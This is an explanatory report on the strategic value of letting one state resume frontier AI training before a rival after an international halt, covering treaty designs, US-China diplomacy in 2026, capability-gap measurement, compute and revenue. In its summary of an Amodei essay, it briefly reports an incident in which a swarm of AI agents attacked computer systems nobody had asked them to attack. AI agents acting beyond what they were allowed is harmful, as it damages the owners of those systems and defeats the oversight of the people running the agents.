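# Strategic Value of Resuming Frontier AI Training Before Rival States

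## What a staggered resumption is and what must be judged

A developer trains an AI system before anyone can use it. Thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months, adjusting billions of numerical settings until the system does well on its training data. Running the finished system for users is a separate job that needs the same kind of chip. Frontier training is the training of systems at least as capable as the best existing ones, and most of it takes place in the United States and China.

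Some researchers and public figures want governments to halt frontier training by international agreement. They fear that people would lose control of systems much more capable than themselves, or that states would use such systems against one another. Most of the proposed halts would eventually end. In a staggered resumption, one state (the first state) may restart training while another (the waiting state) must still hold back, whereas in a simultaneous end every state may restart on the same day. Staggering gives the first state a head start, so judging the arrangement requires working out how much that head start matters and whether the waiting state would tolerate it.

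### What a halt would restrict

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft of such an agreement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that regards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) as a threat to human survival, published it in November 2025. The draft regulates training by compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that training consumes) and measures each run by its total number of arithmetic steps, or FLOP. Runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be illegal, runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit would forbid a good deal of training that falls short of the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1,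 a Chinese model they describe as near-frontier, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, four times the limit.

This is enforceable, at least in principle, because frontier training takes thousands of expensive chips. Under the draft, states would locate existing chips, track new ones, and keep any cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent (about $500,000 worth in 2025) inside monitored facilities. People could keep using existing AI systems, and inspectors would check that the chips were running those systems and not training new ones.

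A limit on compute alone does not stop progress, because better algorithms and data let developers get more capability out of the same number of FLOP. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or weakens verification, and would police the ban through interviews and whistleblowers. If states limit only compute, their researchers will keep improving methods, and the gap between two states at the restart may differ greatly from the gap when the halt began. A research ban would come closer to freezing the gap if it held, but research is much harder to inspect than data centres.

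### How existing proposals would end it

Scher and colleagues give no end date for their halt. They would keep it in place until developers can build superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades. The conditions they have in mind include an "established consensus" that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with caution. None of these conditions singles out a state, so resumption would not be staggered. The training limits also bind the United States and China alike, and the two countries would be the founding members of the council that governs the agreement. However, the draft lists the loss of the American technological lead as a drawback, and that loss is a motive for staggering. A leading state that gives up its lead at the start of a halt has an obvious reason to ask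 for it back at the end, and an earlier restart date would be one way to get it.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a workshop paper from July, has the fullest treatment of how to exit a limit on AI training. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China sign a limit on training compute and would then raise it in steps. A "relaxation condition" is whatever must hold before they raise it.

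Finke looked for precedents in eight treaty regimes. Two protect the environment (the Paris Agreement on climate, and the Vienna and Montreal agreements on the ozone layer). The other six limit arms: the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the later treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright. None defines a condition under which its purpose would be achieved and its limits would lapse. Their exit rules are mostly for dissatisfied members that want to leave. Several let a state withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The required notice ranges from three months in the Biological Weapons Convention to two years in the Washington Naval Treaty. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North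 Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a withdrawal that many other members still do not recognise. Anyone drafting the planned end of an AI halt would therefore have little precedent, and even less for an end that lets some parties resume first.

Finke grades the possible conditions by how accurately they track the real risk, how easily states can verify them, how much sovereignty they leave intact and how much precedent they have. A fixed date is trivial to verify but indicates almost nothing about safety. It also gives the parties time to prepare. Companies that expect a limit to expire can get ready beforehand, and a waiting state that knows its restart date could likewise have its data centres built and filled with chips by then. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness for advanced AI tracks the risk better, but the parties would have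 trouble agreeing on when there had been enough.

The recommendation combines the two. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

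Finke bases the four-month notice period for withdrawal on a scenario in which a state that never signed, and was once far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. The signatories need to be free of the treaty's limits before that data centre is finished. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, but one frontier facility was built in about four, so four months is the longest notice that still protects the signatories against the fastest builder. This is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. The figure also depends on the signatories being unable to reliably detect an outsider's build-up early. With good chip monitoring, they could accept a longer notice period, and if no outsider had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier, Finke would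 omit the withdrawal clause.

Finke sets no order among states either. The closest thing to one is a suggested variation in which moving to the next phase requires only the consent of a chosen subset of signatories. That would give those states more say over the date, but all states would still share the same date.

A resumption could be staggered even if no leading state bargained for it. One of the conditions Finke considers is a report from each signatory on how it would cope with advanced AI. If the parties judged these reports one at a time and let each state restart when its own report passed, states would resume at different times.

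The notice period also limits how long a head start a treaty can impose. Suppose the first state may restart twelve months before the waiting state, and either may withdraw with four months' notice. If the waiting state gives notice on the day its rival restarts, it can legally restart four months later, which cuts the head start from twelve months to four. If it gives notice four months before that day, there is no head start. The drafters would be wise to state in the text that a restart on an agreed date is not an extraordinary event that justifies withdrawal, since under the existing treaties the withdrawing state is usually the judge of its own supreme interests.

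### Where politics stands in December 2026

No halt is in force, and the most prominent recent appeals for restraint do not ask for one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the leading AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress in AI capabilities but wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems had begun to speed up the work of building their successors, and in an incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far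 as that proves possible.

In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He asked instead for legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems improve themselves, and he wanted the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. Amodei runs a company that a halt would badly hurt, so he is not a neutral judge of whether one is feasible. But his plan raises the same problem as a staggered resumption. In the September essay, he promised that coordinated pacing would provide more time while letting the United States keep its lead, and the Chinese government could fairly read that as a request to stay in second place.

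The US and Chinese governments have talked about AI but so far agreed on very little. Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, Donald Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The summit nevertheless produced a "super intelligence" dialogue (Trump's preferred name for AI) and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Both governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026), promised a further exchange in November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report. By 12 November officials were still developing the channel and planned to share methods for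 testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that Trump said afterwards they favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", and that he said the same day that he opposed strong regulation. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, reported the one specific result, which was that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent mentioned no separate session of the dialogue and no limit on training, and he said American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead. Three days before the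 meeting, Washington had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Neither government has offered to stop training, though a warning channel and shared testing methods might one day help to verify a halt.

### Head start, lead and catch-up time

These three quantities are easy to confuse, partly because all of them are measured in months. Suppose two states, A and B, have equally good best AI systems when a halt ends. The treaty lets A restart in January and B in July, so A's head start is six months. A spends its first two months rehiring staff and refitting data centres, then advances at the normal pre-halt pace. By July it has made four months of progress, so its lead is four months.

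Suppose A stops in July. B can copy A's published methods and train its own systems on the outputs of A's, so it moves at twice the normal pace and draws level in September. Its catch-up time is two months. But A is unlikely to stop. If A continues at the normal pace, B closes the gap by only one month of progress per month and draws level in November. If A also doubles its pace, B never catches up. In general, if the lead is L months, the follower moves at v times the normal pace and the leader moves at u times, then the follower draws level in L / (v − u) months, provided v is larger than u. Catch-up time assumes that u is zero, so it understates how long a lead would last if the leader kept moving.

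### The case of two states

The arithmetic changes when the two states start out unequal, as the United States and China do. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause, and Finke assumes an American lead of about seven months. In the simplified example to keep in mind, one state is six months behind when the halt begins, and one of the two may resume twelve months before the other.

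Both states are likely to care which of them restarts first. Suppose for now that the halt freezes the gap at six months, that the first state advances at the normal pace once it restarts, and that nothing leaks to the other state during its extra 12-month wait. If the state that was ahead goes first, its lead grows to 6 + 12 = 18 months by the time the other may restart. If the state that was behind goes first, it catches up in six months and is six months ahead after 12. A simultaneous restart would leave the gap at six months. For the state that was ahead, the order therefore decides whether it ends up 18 months in front or six months behind, a difference of 24 months, or twice the head start.

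All three assumptions are doubtful, and a slightly more general formula shows where each one enters:

lead when the waiting state restarts = g + pH − d

Here g is the first state's advantage on the day it restarts (negative if it is behind), H is its head start in months, p is its pace relative to normal, and d is the progress the waiting state makes from sources such as leaked or published methods, model outputs and departing staff. If d is zero and p is one half, the state that was behind has only caught up after its twelve-month head start. If p is instead two because AI systems speed up AI research, that state is 18 months ahead. Had its rival restarted first, the rival would be 30 months ahead. Most disagreement over staggered resumption is about p and d.

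Someone deciding whether to accept such an arrangement has four judgements to make, best made in order. The first is the size of the lead, meaning the value of that formula on the day the waiting state may restart. The second is how long the lead will last, which depends on how fast each side moves from that day on. The third is what a lead of that size and duration is worth. Being 18 months ahead may bring some extra export revenue, or it may bring a decisive advantage, one large enough for its holder to dictate terms to every rival. The fourth is how the waiting state will respond, which depends on the other three. A government that expects to be a little poorer for two years may well wait, but one that expects its rival to dictate terms has every reason to restart early, in secret if it can. The first state then has only a limited time to detect the restart and react before it loses its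 own position. An early restart can also change the size of the lead, because a waiting state that restarts in month three cuts a twelve-month head start to three months.

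## Measuring the gap at the moment of restart

The starting gap, g in the formula above, is the first number to determine. Published estimates of the gap between the United States and China in 2026 range from a couple of weeks to nine months. They differ partly because of timing, since every major release changes the figure, but much of the spread comes from what people choose to measure.

### Points and months

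Testers compare AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that yield a score. The gap between two countries can be the difference in score between their best systems, or a lag, which is the number of months since the leader's best system was only as good as the follower's is today.

Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial-data company, tracks the difference in score between US and Chinese models. It found Chinese models 6% behind in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). On 9 October, the state-owned newspaper China Daily reported a record-low gap of around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). That figure may rest on different tests, so it may not be comparable with Bloomberg's.

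Percentages like these depend heavily on the scale. Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one, turns their votes into ratings. The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford University's annual AI Index, reported that in March 2026 the top American model was rated 1,503 and the top Chinese model 1,464. The difference of 39 points is 2.7% of the lower rating, but the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 to every rating, the gap would fall to 1.6% without any change in the models. Under the standard formula for such ratings, a 39-point difference means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time.

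A lag in months avoids this problem and has the same unit as a head start. The research group Epoch AI calculates one from its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. For each day, it takes the score of the best Chinese model and finds the last date on which the best US model scored no higher, counting differences of up to one point as ties. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It peaked in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier. At the end of 2025, the lag by this method was about eight months, because no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

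The gap in points and the gap in months can disagree because scores don't always rise at the same rate. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without reasoning have gained six points a year. A seven-point gap equals six months of progress at the faster rate and 14 months at the slower one.

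When the leader releases a model far better than its last one, the score gap widens that day, but the lag does not change, because the new model doesn't affect when the leader passed the follower's level. This may be why the figures for early 2026 look inconsistent. Epoch AI found that from January, the best open-weight models (those that anyone can download) were on average eight points and four months behind the best closed ones, but at 14 points a year, eight points would take almost seven months. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so this is a fair proxy for the gap between the countries.

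### Estimates from 2026

The US government's AI testing centre is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of the Commerce Department. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated up to then, and CAISI (2026) put the lag at about eight months. Its method comes from school testing and treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θ<sub>i</sub> and each task *j* a difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>, and

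probability that model *i* solves task *j* = σ(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>)

where σ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half when ability and difficulty match. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, with equal weight on cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out at 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. Since 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, GPT-5.5 had more than 12 times the odds. The Commerce Department also administers American export controls, so CAISI is not a disinterested party, but its result agrees with Epoch's figure for the end of 2025.

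On 16 July the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, placed it behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, said that "China has caught up in frontier AI". Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks.

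In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated that Kimi K3 lagged by 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis's index and by 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's. The Epoch estimate uses a preliminary score that the analyst worked out from the first results. The analyst still trusts the Epoch estimate more, because 58% of the weight in Artificial Analysis's index falls on short coding problems and on agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions on its own. Epoch's index also accounts for each benchmark's difficulty.

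The choice of index matters so much because a model can lead in one subject and trail far behind in another. Kimi K3 took first place in Arena's ranking for building web pages, The Decoder reported, but it solved only about 39% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems on which some American models come close to 90%. It was also well behind in hacking. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American government institutes, gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. A government that fears cyberattacks should give this result more weight than any general index.

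The largest recent figure, a possible lag of up to nine months, is a forecast. Ahmed (2026) gave it on 27 November in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on the answers of a more capable one). Together, broad tests support a gap of between four and nine months. The smaller estimates rely on the subjects in which Chinese models do best.

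### Where the estimates go wrong

A benchmark stops being informative once both models can solve nearly all of it. On one mathematics contest in CAISI's suite, GPT-5.5 scored 99% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 96%, and on another both scored 96%. On the hacking test, they scored 71% and 32%. When benchmarks saturate, scores bunch near 100% on older tests while harder tests still separate the models. Saturation also makes a gap in percentage points look smaller than it is. A model that fails four problems in a hundred has four times the failure rate of one that fails one, though with so few failures the difference could be due to chance.

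Saturation could explain some of the narrowing of score gaps over the past year, but probably not all of it. When scaling01 rescaled Artificial Analysis's scores to undo the compression near the top, the fastest Chinese companies still had a higher peak rate of improvement than their American rivals.

Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests, or publish only its best results. A sign of either is that the model does much better on its developer's chosen benchmarks than on tasks it cannot have seen. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models that were two months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, included some that are not public, and found V4 Pro closest to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The six-month difference is nearly as large as the average gap. We can't tell from these figures how much of it came from tuning and how much from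 a favourable selection of tests, but either way the developer's figure is a poor basis for a treaty.

Companies also use models internally before they release them. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch on 7 April. Progress made during such a period doesn't appear in the public data until the launch, when the leader's score jumps. Even after the launch, Mythos Preview did not affect the backward-looking estimate of Kimi K3's lag, because Kimi K3 was far behind it. If past trends hold, scaling01 projects that a Chinese model will match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its launch and about twice the backward-looking lag. The range is wide, at roughly nine to 14 months, but for a restart this forward-looking figure is closer to what g should capture, which is how far ahead the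 leader's best system is.

The last problem is that release dates are a proxy for when a country gained a capability. Under Epoch's method, the lag grows by a day each day until the follower releases a better model, then drops. If a follower releases a better model every six months and is four months behind on each release day, its lag grows from four months to ten between releases and averages seven. If it releases only once a year but is still four months behind each time, the average rises to ten.

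The Chinese company Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to become 12 or more if it loses access to computing power abroad, according to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI, another leading Chinese company, has missed its November date for a new flagship model and may not release it until 2027. Part of the resulting increase in the measured lag would come from a real slowdown and part only from later release dates. Delays in US releases reduce the measured lag. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing by US companies could hide another month of their lead.

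### What a halt changes

During a halt, a lag measured by Epoch's method would keep growing even though neither side was training anything better. A state six months behind at the start of a two-year halt would measure as 30 months behind at the end. The parties would have to exclude the halt and express the gap in months of pre-halt progress. At a pre-halt rate of 14 index points a year, an unchanged gap of seven points would still count as six months.

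Whether a halt freezes the gap depends on where it sets the limit. The cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues is low enough to stop both the leader and the follower. If a halt banned only systems at or above the level of the best existing one, the follower could keep training up to just below that level, and most of the gap could close before anyone restarted.

A state's ability to build better models may change during a halt even if its best existing models do not. It might double its stock of chips while running only existing systems on them. Its researchers might find better training methods in small permitted experiments, or leave for other work and lose touch with the field. None of these changes would appear in benchmark results until the first large training run after the halt. The present gap in resources is already much larger than the gap in capability. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic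 alone spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.AI) combined.

The follower's past progress may also be a poor guide to how fast it would progress alone. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (1 December 2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that the useful question is what the gap would look like if the United States slowed down. They separate the Chinese capability that comes from domestic chips, talent and data from the capability that comes from the United States, for instance through distillation or smuggled chips. If the American share is large, China has stayed seven months behind partly because it always had a better American model to learn from. A halt would stop the supply of new American models, and if China restarted first, it would have nobody to learn from once it caught up.

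A sound measurement at the restart would need access to each state's best model, even if it is unreleased, and hard, unseen tasks in several subjects agreed in advance. Inspectors would have to count chips and review permitted research separately. If the treaty let the weaker state restart first, or set the head start according to the gap, each state would have a reason to cheat by hiding its best model or making it underperform.

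### How the error carries into each order

A head start widens the gap if the leader restarts first, but a follower that restarts first must close the gap before it can pull ahead. The table applies the formula to gaps of four and nine months, again assuming a normal pace and no leaks.

| Gap at restart | Head start | Result if the leader goes first | Result if the follower goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
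| 4 months | 6 months | Leader 10 months ahead | Follower 2 months ahead |
| 9 months | 6 months | Leader 15 months ahead | Leader still 3 months ahead |
| 4 months | 12 months | Leader 16 months ahead | Follower 8 months ahead |
| 9 months | 12 months | Leader 21 months ahead | Follower 3 months ahead |

The five-month uncertainty in the gap adds the same uncertainty to the result whichever state restarts first, but it matters more when the follower does. If the leader restarts first, it ends up well ahead under either estimate. If the follower restarts first with a six-month head start, which state is ahead when the leader restarts depends on which estimate is right. Negotiators who wanted to use a head start to bring the two states level would need a much more accurate measurement of the gap than anyone has today.

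## What the first state gains: compute, revenue, researchers and data

The figures in that table are based on both states training at their pre-halt pace once they restart. But a year of frontier training could leave the first state with more chips, money, skilled staff or data, allowing it to train faster and keep extending its lead after the waiting state restarts. Such a gain comes from the head start only if the waiting state could not have made it while waiting, and it won't matter for long if that state can soon match it.

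### Compute

Companies could keep buying chips during a halt on training, because they would need more of them as use of existing systems grew. On the restart date, the first state's companies would gain permission to use their chips for training. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research, including training. During a halt, much of the research half would move to serving users, and a company that restarted would have to move it back, leaving less for paying customers. The company would also have a stronger reason to order new chips than its rivals in the waiting state.

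The United States has far more AI compute than China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running summary of the group's findings, attributes 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Other estimates of China's share range from 5% to 15%. The 5% figure, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, covers what Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025 and excludes smuggled chips. The 15% figure, from AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, is a forecasting group's estimate for 2024. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch's ownership data but measures the share in electricity and gets 11%, presumably because Chinese chips draw about twice as much power for the same work.

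All of these figures are uncertain for China. US Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the known Chinese systems as a lower bound. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, but the figure could be as low as 290,000 or as high as 1.6 million. The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which American rules generally allow. A treaty that counted only the chips on a state's own soil would miss these rented chips.

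A year's head start would do little to reverse a gap of this size. The world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). At that rate, a country with a seventh of America's compute has about as much as America had 20 months earlier. Even if China restarted first, its compute grew 3.3-fold during a twelve-month head start, and American companies bought no chips that year, the United States would still have more than twice as much compute as China.

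China could not grow that fast on its own chips anyway. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. In that case, Epoch AI projects, Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI chips need) and get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte, a combined gap of about a hundredfold. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* also reports that Chinese developers prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is buggy and poorly documented.

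Export controls therefore affect China's compute more than a restart date would. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers a US sale of three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026. That sale would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. It would also more than double the roughly two million H100-equivalents that the smuggling estimate implies China has now. The AI Futures Project thinks the American lead would shrink to almost nothing by 2030 if the controls were weakly enforced, and could last until 2035 or beyond if they were strongly enforced. Either forecast could be badly wrong, but they differ by at least five years, while the head starts under discussion are six or twelve months.

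Some of the shortage results from Beijing's own policy. *The Great Divide*, a Boston Consulting Group study by Lang, Duranton and colleagues (2026), reports that large Chinese firms have not had permission to deploy the advanced chips that Washington now lets them buy, and that state-funded data centres must use domestic chips. The Chinese government could reverse this policy while it waited.

#### How much compute one project gets

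A country's total compute matters less than the amount its best developer can use. Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind and 1.2 million for Anthropic. OpenAI alone had nearly as much compute as all of China. Chinese compute is also scattered. The AI Futures Project put DeepSeek at barely 1% of the world's total. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

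The Chinese government could pool the country's AI compute, as it does in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where two-thirds goes to one national effort. Two-thirds of two million H100-equivalents would be about 1.3 million, slightly more than Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Pooling requires a government order and some rewiring of data centres, but no frontier training, so China could end the wait with a much stronger project than it had at the start. The United States has even more room to do the same. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used fewer than four million of the roughly 12 million H100-equivalents in the country.

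JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) argues that hardware comparisons miss much of the competition, because DeepSeek's R1 model revealed a far narrower gap than most people expected. This is a fair objection, since China is about 20 months behind in compute by the calculation above but only four to nine months behind in capability. The capability gap is smaller partly because American companies split their country's compute between them, and partly because methods leak from leaders to followers. Compute is still the input that a follower would find hardest to replace if the leaks stopped.

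#### How fast a state can add to it

If the first state's companies ordered more chips on the day they were allowed to restart, and delivery took as long as it has in Anthropic's recent expansion, much of the order would arrive after a twelve-month head start had ended. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces that expansion. Anthropic announced a $50 billion programme in November 2025. Lenders are paying for its chips in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, and they expect to have paid out $24 billion of $34.5 billion by summer 2027, some 20 months after the announcement. Anthropic's partners used five sites at once because land with a large power connection and the necessary permits was harder to find than money.

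Frontier facilities can be built faster, as Finke's four-month example shows, but the waiting state can also build while it waits. China is well placed to do this because of its energy advantage over the United States, which JPMorganChase's analysts think is growing. An American wait would be different because American companies can get chips more easily than electricity. A treaty meant to hold both states' compute constant would have to restrict construction and chip deliveries as well as training.

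Worldwide chip production also limits how much resuming training can speed up chip orders. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. OpenAI quadrupled its compute in each of the last two years by taking a growing share of that output, but its share cannot grow indefinitely.

Any chips the first state adds will work for years, and Anthropic has leased its new ones for five. But they soon become a small part of the state's total. If a head start leaves a state with 30% more chips than it would otherwise have had, and other purchases keep expanding its stock 3.3-fold a year, the extra chips equal 9% of the rest of the stock after one year and less than 3% after two.

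### Revenue

Selling access to a better model brings in money for more chips, which can be used to train a still better model. You and Bye (2026) describe this loop in *An update on AI's most important number* and think that both new capabilities and wider adoption have driven the growth in sales. If the loop is strong, a head start would compound, because the first state's companies would spend a year selling models that the waiting state's companies were not allowed to build.

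OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*), and by 31 October its annualized revenue was about $81 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*). OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion in October, some $20 billion less than earlier reports had said (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). The two companies' figures are not quite comparable because, when a customer buys through a cloud provider, Anthropic books the full price and OpenAI books only its own share.

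Leading AI companies spend most of their revenue on compute. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion, or about 60% of its revenue, on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly its current annual revenue. The cloud and technology companies that build the data centres spend far more. Lang and colleagues put capital spending by the top American technology companies at over $400 billion in 2025, compared with $63 billion in China, and expect the American figure to exceed $800 billion in 2026.

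#### A year with no foreign competition

Nobody has tried to estimate what a national monopoly on new models would earn, but a rough calculation can start from the two companies' combined sales rate of about $130 billion a year. The assumptions are that this rate would double over the next year if they could offer only their existing models, as more customers adopted them, and triple if they could also sell new ones. Both multiples are guesses. With steady growth, they would sell about $190 billion over the year in the first case and $240 billion in the second. If 60% of the extra $50 billion went on compute, that would be $30 billion, less than 4% of what the top American technology companies expect to invest in 2026.

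The gain would be larger by the end of the year, when sales would be running at $390 billion a year instead of $260 billion. If that difference lasted and 60% of it went on compute, it would pay for almost $80 billion of compute a year. Whether it lasts depends on customers staying after the waiting state's companies release new models of their own.

These customers might not stay. Drawing on Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that customers can leave at any time, but the company must pay for its compute even if they do. A lead in sales can also disappear quickly. At the start of 2026, Anthropic was earning $9 billion a year and OpenAI more than twice as much. By the end of July, Anthropic was ahead, at a reported $65 billion to OpenAI's roughly $40 billion. Even allowing for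 the difference in accounting, OpenAI's large head start had not protected it. OpenAI's revenue then stayed flat from the end of September to the end of November, nearly 20% below its internal projections for the quarter, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

Scarce compute and competition also weaken the loop. Companies need chips to serve new users, and in April Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even record capital spending was not buying enough compute to meet demand. A better model would therefore help a company raise prices more than add users, and price rises would be modest if several companies in the first state were selling similar models.

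Investors will also pay for chips before the sales exist. When Anthropic announced its $50 billion programme, its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Lenders committed nearly $50 billion to the project, and Google and Broadcom, which gain from the deployment, covered much of the risk. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). By July it was planning $856 billion of compute spending, up from $600 billion in February, and expected to use up $278 billion in cash in the process (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). A waiting state with a firm restart date could ask investors for the same kind of advance, but its companies would pay more to borrow if lenders feared the date might slip.

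This dependence on borrowing also makes the first state's companies more eager to restart. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, and $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). A company with such large commitments would find it hard to survive a year of waiting without government help while its rivals abroad sold better models.

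#### Why the order matters more for Chinese sales

If the United States restarted first, its companies would have few sales to take from Chinese rivals. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, by Epoch AI's estimate, or around $13 billion a year at current rates. Much of that comes from China, where American models are mostly unavailable. If China restarted first, its companies could double their revenue by winning a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's sales.

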